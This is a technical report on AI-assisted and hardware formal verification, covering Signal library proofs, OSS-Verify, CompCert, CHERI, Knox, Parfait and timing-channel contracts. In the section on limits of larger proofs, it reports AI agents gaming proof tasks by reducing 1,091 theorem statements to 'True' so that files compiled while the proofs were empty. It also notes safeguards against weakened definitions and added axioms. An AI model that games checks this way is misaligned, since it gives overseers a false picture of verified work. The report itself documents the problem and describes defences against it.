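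Wang and colleagues report that the first verified version was 42,000 lines of Rocq, written over five years with about three person-years of effort. That is far less effort than seL4 took, but it was still work for specialists.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for verifying software, along with proofs about libsignal, the library that carries out the encryption in the Signal messaging app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks.

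The proofs concern a compiled build of libsignal for Linux on AArch64, Arm's 64-bit instruction set. Because they are about the compiled file, nobody has to trust the compiler, and engineers could apply the method to programs written in other languages. The proofs instead rely on the accuracy of a formal description of how the machine executes instructions.

Two parts of Signal's protocol are in scope. PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even when one of them is offline, using key material that the offline person left on a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. An attacker who steals the current keys should not be able to work out earlier ones, and should lose access to later messages once the two devices have exchanged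 fresh key material. This recovery requires that the attacker no longer control the device, because anyone who does can keep reading its secrets regardless of the protocol.

Tom's Hardware describes the work as a series of exchanges between people and agents. The researchers first fixed the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as writing specifications and proving them. Before anything was proved about Signal, agents defined in Lean what each AArch64 instruction does, how registers, memory and system calls behave, and how a Linux process runs. People and agents then drafted the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. This stage produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean, including the mathematical reasoning about the protocol. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the instructions in the compiled file do what the specifications describe.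 Finally, agents audited the result and marked about one per cent of it for people to examine.

The 5.3 million lines are the unusual part. Cryptographers have long proved theorems about protocols on paper or in special tools, but DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri point out that real vulnerabilities often lie in the gap between a protocol's design and its code. For example, a correct proof about the Triple Ratchet would not protect people whose app stored a key in the wrong place.

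The guarantee depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that nobody has proved, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. A team could read them all and still miss a mistake. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography is correct. For each basic routine, it relies on a contract (here, a statement of what the routine returns when its caller meets certain conditions) and does not check the code behind it. If a routine gives a wrong answer on rare inputs, its contract is false and the theorem's guarantee no longer covers the app. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. As Libnanews notes, PQXDH is designed to keep messages confidential against a quantum computer, but its mutual authentication still depends on a problem that is hard only for ordinary computers.

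To check that the specifications distinguished good code from bad, the researchers reintroduced two long-fixed bugs into a separate copy of the library. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the system could not verify the faulty versions. ETV Bharat goes further, reporting that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is the better form of the mutation test, and it shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude both bugs.

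The researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications, which determine whether a proof is useful. A security property for a messaging protocol has to state which secrets an attacker may steal, when, and which messages should stay private afterwards. Published analyses answer these questions for idealised protocols, and the researchers found that writing specifications against real code was a severe test of that literature. Their experience suggests that, at present, "AI verified it" means that agents did nearly all the proving but people still had to work out what to prove.

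Some claims about the project are overstated. Tom's Hardware writes that Signal is safe, but later concedes that the proof would probably not catch an app altered to copy its users' messages. ETV Bharat extends the result to WhatsApp in its headline. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but a proof about one compiled build of libsignal does not apply to another company's app, or even to a build for a different phone.

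According to UA.News, DeepMind's project went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code, and DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost. The company Cryspen did some of that earlier work. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, the component that makes the ratchet resistant to quantum computers. At the time, Cryspen considered verification of all of Signal's code to be "still some distance away". DeepMind has since come much closer to that goal but has not reached it.

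This is the most encouraging of the software results for a licensed accelerator. Exchanging a nonce and a signed permit is much simpler than encrypting a conversation whose keys keep changing. If agents can verify a compiled Signal library in a month, verifying a permit routine should be feasible, given an agreed specification.

### Proofs that reuse an existing specification

In a project called OSS-Verify, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried to avoid the labour of writing specifications. Many open-source libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds a library many random inputs to try to make it crash. Lim and colleagues explain how OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem. A tool compiles the library and harness into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks so that an invalid memory access causes a crash. Another tool generates the statement that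 this program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. A Claude agent then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it.

The agents completed proofs for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a bug in an image decoder that appears only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random testing would be very unlikely to find it. When an agent finds a genuine bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem about the repaired version, so users benefit only once the copy they run includes the repair.

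People use libraries in more ways than a harness does, as Lim and colleagues show with a small example. Their library opens a stream of data and lets a program read it in pieces. It should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly uses the total length as the limit. If the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 remain for the second request, but the library copies 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, when the remaining length equals the total length, so a proof that the harness never crashes is correct even though the library is faulty.

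A permit routine could fail in the same way. A harness that installed one permit and stopped could never expose a replay, because a replay uses the permit a second time. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof about the harness covers every program that calls the library legally. They built these harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as challenges, because the proofs must handle call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

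### Where verified software still failed

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr ran the best-known test of CompCert, described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, at some point produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's errors came from its front end, which had no proof at the time. After its developers fixed the front end, about six processor-years of further testing found no wrong code and none of the optimisation bugs common in other compilers.

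One of the CompCert faults came from an omission in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The model left out that limit, so the proof treated the instruction as legal. The theorem was true of the model, but the real processor could not encode the instruction. The assembler rejected the code, which made this fault easy to notice.

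*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed. The other three were in specifications. For example, one specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once, so a system that carried out a request twice could still meet it. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols.

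The more recent case of lean-zip fits this pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proofs about the compression code assumed to be correct.

| Defect | Where it was | Relation to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert's wrong code (2011) | front end | outside the proof's scope |
| CompCert's oversized number (2011) | description of the PowerPC processor | inside the trusted model |
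| 11 bugs in three distributed systems (2017) | layer between proved code and operating system | outside the scope, though the proofs assumed it was correct |
| 3 bugs in the same systems | specifications | inside the scope, but the specification was too weak or wrong |
| 2 bugs in the same systems | verification tools | in the trusted base |
| lean-zip's memory error (2026) | Lean's runtime | in the trusted base |

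None of these bugs made a proved theorem false. They were all in places that the proofs assume to be correct or don't cover, which fits Klein's remark about where an attacker would have to look.

It would help if makers stated clearly which places those are. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its collaborators did so for FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. The team does not promise that these three versions agree, but it provides a tool to help people compare them by hand. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen warns in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) against simplifying guarantees for a wider audience,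 and announces that the company is revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

### The falling cost of proof

Wang and colleagues ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean to measure how much less labour proof engineering now takes. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel, and the port took about six weeks. The source modules contained 149,038 lines of Rocq, and the agents had to reconstruct 4,908 proofs. Of the expert's 1,071 interventions, 88.8 per cent were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction.

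The GPT-6 Astra model then worked on improving the compiler for 24 hours, on the condition that the correctness theorem still held. On 29 small tests, the resulting compiler's programs ran 11.7 per cent faster than those of the original CompCert, although part of this gain may already have been present in the port before the model began. This is close to the division of labour in the 2023 plan, since an AI rewrote the software freely while a fixed theorem limited the errors it could introduce.

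The change has been even larger in mathematics. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that agents wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Anthropic had expected the task to take years.

| Project | Size | Time | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | about 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 20 person-years | no comparable proof |
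| CompCert, first verified version | 42,000 lines of Rocq | about 3 person-years over five years | no comparable proof |
| CompCert in Lean (2026) | 4,908 proofs | six weeks | complete proofs in Rocq |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | Andrew Wiles's proof of 1995 and a large library of formal mathematics |
| AlphaProof Code (2026) | about 6.5 million lines of Lean | four weeks | earlier proofs about parts of Signal's code |

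The recent figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. Klein's team had to work out how to verify a kernel at all, whereas the agents that ported CompCert had a complete proof to follow. Line counts are also a poor measure, because agents write long proofs. Even so, proofs now take less human effort, since no group of people could have written 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks.

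Progress has been greatest where a precise statement already existed. A port can copy its statements from the original, and Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line. For cryptographic standards, the published text supplies much of the specification. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes an AI-driven proof, 142,152 lines of Rocq long, that covers 55 function definitions in a C library for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The result for signing assumes that random sampling succeeds and that the method finds a signature before a counter overflows. A licensed accelerator could use ML-DSA for its permits, so work like this could replace one of the accelerator's assumptions with a proof. There is no published standard for what the issuer should permit.

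### What limits larger proofs

Besides checking the specifications, people have to check that agents proved what they were asked to prove. During the CompCert port, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The files had still compiled without errors. If Wang and colleagues had started on the proofs before the audit, part of the compiler's verification would have been empty. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time scheduling, guards against similar tricks, such as weakening a definition or adding an axiom. A separate process checks that nothing outside the proof has changed, apart from imports of trusted libraries. The system's designers acknowledge that nobody has verified this process.

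Engineers are also tempted to widen the trusted base to save time on very large proofs. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a proof that took about 478,000 processor-hours. To make this practical, the researchers let Lean accept the results of compiled programs without checking each step in the kernel. Lean did not check that the compiled programs matched their current definitions, and the researchers got it to accept a proof of a false statement by using a toy program compiled from an out-of-date definition. They therefore also describe a second version of the proof in which the kernel checks everything.

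Smaller teams face more ordinary limits. *libshrincs* (2026), a C library with a machine-checked security proof, was developed on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, which often had room for only one agent to run Rocq at a time. Maintenance is a longer-term problem, because a change to the specification may require repairs to both the security proof and the proof about the C code. The developer thinks that no cryptographic library in real use should depend on one company's AI model for those repairs, but had not yet tested whether openly available models could make them. Cryspen has shown a workable routine for Signal's engineers, in which the proofs run automatically after each code change and raise an error if the change breaks them.

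Some kinds of program remain difficult to verify. OSS-Verify handles only single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, whereas accelerators and operating systems do many things at once. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that its method covers ordinary Rust code but needs other tools for "unsafe" blocks, where programmers manage memory directly. Firmware contains a lot of unsafe code because it has to control the hardware.

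Several organisations are working on these limits. The Beneficial AI Foundation, whose work Tegmark presented in 2026, develops tools that show which functions in a project have proofs and which depend on unproved ones. It is applying them to curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses. AlphaProof Code relied on assumptions about this kind of arithmetic, some of which a finished proof could remove. Lean is also part of Signal Shot, a joint effort with other groups to verify Signal's software. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a public contest for proofs about the library that nearly all Rust programs use, and predicts that full verification will take a long time.

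Theorem, one of the new companies, used AI models in *lf-lean* to translate 97 per cent of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. A program generated the correctness conditions from the original text, so nobody had to write them. By Logical Intelligence's own figures, its *Aleph Prover* succeeded on 94 per cent of 100 software verification tasks, against 69 per cent for its nearest rival. Success on separate tasks does not show that a prover can handle a whole system.

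*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used AI agents to build verified programs that check the answers of automatic solvers, the kind of tool in which TBTL found its bug. For the Rust code evaluated, this removed Z3, a widely used solver, from the trusted base. The result still depends on trusting the proof kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications. It also depends on trusting the processor that runs all of these, as does every other project described here. For the accelerator, this means H is still an assumption, and only a proof about the circuit can replace it.

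## From software proofs to circuit proofs

The software proofs all assume H, that the processor does what its manual describes. Engineers have replaced this assumption with a proof for a few small processors, and in one case they found about 30 faults while doing so. But H is too weak to guarantee secrecy. A processor can follow its manual exactly and still reveal a program's secrets through how long it takes to run, because the manual does not specify timing.

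### From instructions to transistors

Suppose the firmware of a licensed accelerator lowers the stored allowance by one. At the level of the instruction set, which the processor's manual describes, this takes three instructions, which load the allowance from memory, subtract one and store the result. The microarchitecture is how a particular processor carries out those instructions. The processor may work on several at once, start later ones early and keep the new allowance in a cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. The register-transfer level, written in a language such as Verilog, describes this as registers updated each clock cycle and the logic between them. A synthesis program translates this description into logic gates. The factory builds each gate from transistors, whose voltages only approximate the zeros and ones of the levels above.

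A refinement proof connects two of these layers by showing that the lower one never does anything the upper one forbids. For a processor, that means

behaviours of the circuit ⊆ behaviours that the instruction set allows

seL4's proof about its C code has the same form. Refinements combine, because a subset of a subset is a subset, so a proof about the processor would carry seL4's guarantees down to the register-transfer level. Most hardware proofs stop there.

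The two layers do not run in step, since one instruction may take many clock cycles. Engineers therefore define a relation c ~ s between a state c of the circuit and a state s of the instruction set. Roughly, it holds if the circuit's registers and memory will match s once the instructions in progress have finished. They prove that the starting states are related, and then that

c ~ s ⇒ c′ ~ s′

where s′ is the state that the manual prescribes after the next instruction and c′ is the circuit's state on completing it. By induction, the circuit then agrees with the manual however long it runs.

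### CHERI, Morello and the chips that implement them

An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a memory address, and a program can compute any number. CHERI, a research project led from the University of Cambridge, replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the region it may access, a list of permitted operations and a one-bit tag that marks it as valid. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* explains that the hardware clears the tag whenever a program writes ordinary data over a capability, so a program cannot forge one from raw bits. A program can narrow a capability's bounds or permissions but cannot widen them.

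CHERI would suit the firmware of a licensed accelerator. The start-up code could give the licensing routine the only capability that covers the stored allowance, so no other code could write to it. A proof-carrying-code policy can achieve the same thing but needs a new proof for every program, whereas CHERI hardware enforces the rule on programs that nobody has examined.

The protection depends on a property called reachable capability monotonicity. Let reach(s) be the set of capabilities that the running code could obtain from state s, either directly from registers or by loading them from memory it may read. Then for any ordinary run from s₀ to sₙ,

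reach(sₙ) ⊆ reach(s₀)

"Ordinary" excludes controlled transfers to code in another security domain. In 2022, Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved this property for Morello, Arm's experimental version of CHERI, in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*. They started from Arm's 62,000-line machine-readable specification, which became 210,000 lines when translated into Isabelle. To keep the proof manageable, they identified four fairly simple properties that each instruction must have, and proved once that any sequence of instructions with those properties is monotonic. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. They worked from weekly snapshots while Arm was still changing the design, so Arm could fix the bugs they found before finalising the hardware.

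The theorem assumes that nobody changes the mapping from virtual to physical addresses during the run, attaches an external debugger or enables the privileged instructions that create capabilities. Nobody has verified the translation into Isabelle, although the team tested the specification against Arm's compliance suite. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) covers another property of the same architecture, the secure encapsulation of software components in the presence of arbitrary unknown code.

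It makes sense to start with the architecture, because a flaw there would appear in every chip that conforms to it. But the theorem covers only conforming chips, and Bauereiss and colleagues did not try to show that Arm's chip conforms, which they describe as an extremely challenging task. Their result therefore has the same form as a software proof, H ⇒ S, with monotonicity as S.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports around 30 bugs in the register-transfer description of CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source processor for small embedded devices, which uses a reduced version of CHERI. Four of the bugs broke monotonicity. A correct architecture would not have protected anyone who used chips with those four bugs, because the circuit let programs gain authority that the instruction set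 denied them.

Most of the bugs involved the capability features, which are harder to build than to specify. Full upper and lower bounds would take as much space as two more addresses, so the chip stores two nine-bit fields and an exponent, much like a floating-point number, and reconstructs the bounds when needed. Some combinations of address and bounds can't be encoded this way, and the circuit also has to detect those.

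Ploix and colleagues automatically translated the official specification into a hardware language and used the result as a reference model. They proved that the processor and the model produce the same endless stream of memory reads and writes if they start in the same state. They mainly used k-induction, which means assuming that a property has held for k clock cycles in a row and proving that it holds in the next. This step often fails because of a state the chip can never reach, and the engineer then has to find and prove an invariant that excludes that state. They also proved that the processor does not get stuck, provided that memory responds within a fixed time, which rules out a chip that is safe only because it does nothing.

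This is a proof of H for a real, if small, processor, but it compares only the order and content of the memory accesses. Two processors could produce identical streams of accesses at different speeds, and the difference in speed could depend on a secret.

### Correct answers can still leak

A device might check a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stop at the first mismatch. All of its answers are correct, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess if the first digit is right, and longer again if the first two are. An attacker who can measure the delay can find each digit separately in at most ten guesses, and therefore the whole PIN in at most 40 instead of 10,000.

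The timing leak makes a limit on guesses less effective. An attacker who guesses blindly and is allowed ten attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. With the leak, the attacker can start at 0000 and raise one digit at a time, so the number of guesses needed is one more than the sum of the PIN's digits. Ten attempts are then enough for every PIN whose digits add up to nine or less. This covers 715 of the 10,000 possible PINs, which raises the chance of success to about 7 per cent.

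Ordinary refinement does not exclude this leak, and Lau (2026) explains why in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*. A specification usually has to leave timing open so that designers can add caches and other optimisations. Suppose it allows a device to answer after one or two cycles. A device that takes one cycle when a secret bit is 0 and two when it is 1 meets the specification but reveals the bit. To keep the bit secret, the specification must also restrict what the response time can depend on.

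### Knox and Parfait

In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, MIT researchers Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) introduced a definition that covers both correctness and secrecy, along with a tool called Knox. They applied the definition to hardware security modules (HSMs), small devices that guard a secret and perform one task with it. Their simplest device releases a stored secret to anyone who enters the right PIN and refuses after ten wrong guesses. The device is probably the closest thing yet to a provable contract in hardware, because it performs a sensitive action only after checking a formally specified rule, and the proof covers both its circuit and its software.

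The specification is an ordinary short program. It has variables for the secret, the PIN and the number of bad guesses, and operations to store and retrieve. The circuit, on the other hand, has only wires. Whoever controls the host computer can set its input wires, read its output wires and wait for the next clock cycle. Two programs connect the levels. The driver, which is part of the specification, turns an operation such as "retrieve with PIN 1234" into signals on the wires and reads the reply. The emulator works in the other direction. It has to imitate the signals on the output wires for any input whatsoever, but its only access to the secret data is through the operations in the specification. The definition, called information-preserving refinement, requires that nobody can tell these two arrangements apart:

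circuit, with the driver ≈ specification, with the emulator

If such an emulator exists, any attack on the wires is also an attack on the specification, because the attacker could run the emulator in place of the device. No emulator can reproduce the delay of the digit-by-digit comparison, because that delay depends on how many digits match, while the specification reveals only whether the whole guess is right.

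Athalye and colleagues found a subtler fault in their own PIN device, which took longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the count after a correct one. An attacker could have cut the power between those two moments and so tried every PIN without using up the ten guesses. The code was correct and even safe against accidental power loss, but it failed the proof. Through the proof for a one-time password device, they also found a division whose duration depended on secret data.

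The emulator must not be too powerful, because with unlimited time it could factor a public key to recover the private one and then imitate a device that leaked the private key. In Knox, a person checks this by reading the emulator's code. The check is easy because the project's emulators do about as much work per cycle as the circuit itself.

Knox treats the hardware and software as a single circuit, with the program as the contents of its read-only memory. This approach could not handle public-key signatures, because the gap between the mathematical specification and the circuit was too large for an automatic solver. In 2024, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* with Parfait, which divides the proof into steps from the specification to a verified program, then to C, assembly and finally the circuit. They proved that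 information-preserving refinement is transitive, so the proofs of the separate steps combine into a proof about the whole device. The steps to C and assembly could reuse existing compilers, including CompCert.

| Device | Specification | Driver | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup (Knox) | 32 | 110 | 2,670 | 190 |
| Password hasher (Knox) | 5 | 90 | 3,020 | 240 |
| One-time-password token (Knox) | 10 | 80 | 2,950 | 360 |
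| Certificate signer on the Ibex processor (Parfait) | 40 | 100 | 13,500 | 2,300 |

The figures are lines of code, excluding the definitions of standard algorithms. With those definitions included, the token's specification is 180 lines, which a person can still read in an afternoon. Verifying the signer took 80 hours of computing because a single signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles and the tool has to follow the circuit through all of them. A developer moved the design to a different processor in only two hours.

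The verified signer would be more useful to the issuer of permits than to the accelerator. The issuer needs to sign permits without revealing its key, and a device that provably does this would be very useful. The accelerator stores no signing secret, so it mainly needs to check signatures correctly. The signer is slow, producing 1.1 signatures a second compared with 12 to 14 for two commercial products, but one device could renew weekly permits for about 665,000 chips.

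The trusted base includes parts familiar from the software proofs: the specification, the driver, the solver Z3 and the proof checkers. Parfait also joins the proofs from its different tools with written arguments that no machine has checked. Its compiler from the verified language to C has only a partial proof, on paper. The tool that turns Verilog into a mathematical model must also be correct.

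Randomness is a more awkward omission for the accelerator. Knox's specifications are deterministic, so they cannot describe a true random number generator. Athalye and colleagues suggest a pseudo-random generator that the host computer seeds when it first sets up the device. But an accelerator's host belongs to the owner, who is the likely attacker. An owner who chose the seeds could make the nonces repeat and then reuse old permits. In an MIT thesis, Zhao (2024) extended Knox's definition to devices with true random number generators.

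The largest omission, physical attacks, is deliberate. Both projects defend against someone who has taken over the host computer remotely. Such an attacker can send any digital signal but cannot open the case, apply the wrong voltage or measure power use and radiation, all of which the owner of an accelerator can do. The prototypes also ran on programmable chips, which engineers configure after manufacture. For convenience, the Knox prototype used a different kind of memory from the one in the proof's model. This is harmless in an experiment, but it shows how easily a device can differ from its model.

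### Spectre and the instructions that never happened

An instruction set describes a program as running one instruction at a time, but fast processors start later instructions before earlier ones finish. When a program reaches a branch whose condition depends on slow memory, the processor guesses the path and starts executing the instructions on it. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores the registers and memory, and under the instruction set's rules those instructions never ran. But the processor does not remove any data they loaded into the cache, so later accesses to that data are faster.

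Spectre, which became public in 2018, exploits this difference. An attacker influences the guesses so that the victim's processor briefly follows a path the program would never have taken, reads a secret and leaves a trace of it in the cache. The attacker then recovers the secret by timing memory accesses. Lau recounts that nearly every high-performance processor sold since the mid-1990s was vulnerable to this class of attack, which crossed the boundaries between programs, between customers of the same cloud provider and even between a web page and its browser.

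Spectre breaks the assumption that a program can reveal information only through instructions it actually executes. The affected theorems are still true, but they don't rule out a program learning the contents of memory it cannot read. The seL4 proofs still show that one program cannot read another's memory, as the instruction set defines reading. CHERI's monotonicity theorem also still holds, since it is about which capabilities code can obtain and not about traces in a cache.

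Cryptographers already defended against timing attacks by writing code whose branches and memory addresses never depend on secrets. Spectre weakened this defence too, because code can follow the rule on every path it actually takes and still break it on a path the processor runs on a wrong guess. Chip makers responded with a series of patches, and researchers then found related leaks that the patches had not covered. Intel had excluded such leaks from the threat model of SGX, its trusted execution environment, and an attack called Foreshadow later extracted SGX's central cryptographic keys.

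In 1973, Butler Lampson had already described the general problem of programs leaking information through a system's performance. American security standards of the 1980s required formal analysis of other hidden channels but accepted informal analysis of timing, because formal timing analysis was not yet technically feasible.

### Row-hammer and the cells below the circuit

Row-hammer breaks a lower-level assumption about memory. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Frequently accessing one row can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows, and if a cell loses enough charge before the memory refreshes it, its bit changes. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write.

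A complete proof at the register-transfer level could in principle have exposed Spectre, because that level describes both speculative execution and the cache. It could not have exposed row-hammer, because the charge in a memory cell appears only in a model of the physical device. CHERI is also vulnerable to row-hammer wherever its tags are stored in ordinary memory. If a bit flip set the wrong tag, plain data could become a valid capability that no instruction had created.

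Manufacturers added defences that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but these have not stopped the attacks. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, the current generation of main memory. Despite the built-in defences, it changed bits in all 15 of the SK Hynix modules they tested, and they used it to take full control of an ordinary computer. The same year, a group at the University of Toronto showed with GPUHammer that graphics memory is vulnerable too. They changed bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, and a single well-placed change to a neural network's weights reduced the network's accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In 2026 the group presented GPUBreach, which alters the GPU's records of which program may use which memory and so gives the attacker access to other programs' data.

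After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised switching on error correction, which repairs single changed bits but somewhat reduces speed and memory capacity. It defends well against the changes reported in GPUHammer, but it can fail when several bits in the same word change. For the licensed accelerator, it would be safer to store the allowance in registers beside the circuit that checks permits than in such memory. The allowance would then no longer depend on one assumption about memory cells, although the model weights and the programs that run on the chip still would.

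### Contracts that cover time

The usual remedy for timing channels is a leakage contract, which extends the agreement between hardware and software by listing everything that may influence how long a program takes. The common version for cryptography lists the branches the program takes, the memory addresses it uses, and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. Programmers have to keep secrets from affecting these, and chip designers have to make sure nothing else affects the timing.

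Until recently, both sides mostly assumed the contract held. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Parfait also uses, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time. That time varies on Arm's Cortex-M3 processor, so code that is secure under the contract could leak secrets there. Parfait avoids this problem by checking one program on one processor, cycle by cycle, but that work has to be repeated for every new combination.

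Lau proved a contract for a whole processor, so that it covers any program that obeys the rules. Her theorem, for a method she calls Granite, states that there is some fixed function f with

outputs in each clock cycle = f(public inputs, leakage trace)

where the leakage trace is the list of events that the contract allows to influence timing. Secrets are not among the inputs of f, so they can affect the outputs only through that list. The theorem leaves f open, which gives designers room to optimise. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero, as long as the contract lists "an input was zero" among the permitted events.

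Lau shows that f exists by running a second copy of the processor in the proof, with dummy values in place of the secrets, and giving it only the leakage trace. She then proves that the two copies always behave alike on the outside. Knox's emulator works in much the same way. Lau's processor is simple, but it does predict branches. Adding the predictor took less than a day and required no change to the contract. The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract, which did not treat certain interrupt settings as public.

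For software, Lau wrote a verified program that checks whether compiled code keeps secrets out of the leakage trace. It accepted an existing implementation of the cipher Salsa20, and the two proofs together give a single theorem about that code on that circuit. The contract no longer has to be trusted, because it is only an intermediate step in the combined proof. If Lau had described the instruction set wrongly, either one of the two proofs would have failed or the final theorem would still hold. About 200 lines of code that translate the design into a standard hardware language remain unproved.

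Programs that share a chip need a separate guarantee, which Lau's second method, MTIsolation, provides. Its specification treats each program as if it ran on its own machine, connected to the others only through an explicit interface. A proof that the shared chip behaves like these separate machines rules out leaks through shared caches, including undiscovered ones. Her multicore processor isolates programs by dividing its resources into fixed shares and erasing leftover state when it switches between programs. Fixed shares reduce performance because one program cannot use resources that another leaves idle.

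The seL4 developers have pursued the same goal in the operating system, with an approach called time protection. Their modified kernel gives each program its own part of the shared caches. It clears the processor's small internal stores whenever it switches programs, then waits so that every switch takes the same time. The kernel can clear only what the hardware lets it clear, so other researchers added an instruction to a RISC-V processor that resets this state. According to Lau, their evidence that it works is experimental. A machine-checked proof of time protection, published in 2023, covers a general model of an operating system but not seL4's code. The seL4 proofs therefore still do not cover timing, as noted in seL4's list of assumptions.

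None of these results covers a processor as complex as those in a data centre. Parfait's researchers say they would need new techniques for chips that execute instructions out of order, and Lau's designs execute them in order and support only part of an instruction set. Her theorems also do not require the processor to make progress, so one that does nothing could satisfy them. AI agents may reduce the labour these proofs take, as they have for software, but finding invariants in a large design is harder than porting an existing proof.

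A licensed accelerator may not need a proof on that scale. Petrie's security blocks are tiny compared with the H100's roughly 80 billion transistors, so engineers could probably verify the permit-checking part with existing methods. Verifying that part would not catch the last faulty chip in the table of specifications, which computes on circuits that the enable signal does not control. To exclude that chip, engineers would have to show that every useful path through the accelerator depends on the signal. This property is much simpler than full correctness, but it involves all 80 billion transistors. A proof at the register-transfer level would also establish it only for the design that the maker sends to the factory.

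## Cryptographic assumptions and remote attestation

Even a complete proof about the accelerator's circuit would leave two assumptions unproven, that nobody can forge the issuer's signature and that the issuer knows what kind of chip it is dealing with and what that chip is running. A nonce alone cannot establish the second. Cryptographers support the first with theorems about mathematical problems. Chip makers support the second with remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which code it is running. So far, the signature schemes have resisted attack much better than the chips that use them.

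### What "provably secure" means

A security proof begins by defining a game. For signatures, the attacker receives the public key, may ask for signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. This game fits the accelerator's owner, who sees many genuine permits and has some influence over the requests. The game gives the attacker no access to the signer's hardware, so it does not cover an attacker who steals the private key or measures the signing device's power use.

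The proof itself is a reduction. Suppose that some program A wins the game. The cryptographer constructs a program B that takes an instance of a hard mathematical problem, disguises it as a public key and gives it to A. B then answers A's requests for signatures, which takes some ingenuity because B does not have the private key, and turns A's forgery into a solution to the problem. If no feasible program can solve the problem, no feasible program can win the game. The bound usually has the form

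Adv(scheme; t, q) ≤ L · Adv(problem; t′) + δ

The left side is the best chance of forgery for an attacker who takes t steps and makes q requests. The right side includes the best chance of solving the problem in t′ steps, where t′ is slightly more than t. L is the loss in the reduction, and δ covers accidents such as two random numbers coinciding.

A larger L weakens the guarantee. In the original proof for one RSA-based signature scheme, L is roughly the number of hashes the attacker can compute. If the attacker can compute 2⁶⁰ hashes and has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of solving the RSA problem, the proof guarantees only that the probability of forgery is at most about 2⁻⁴⁰. The scheme may be much stronger than the proof shows.

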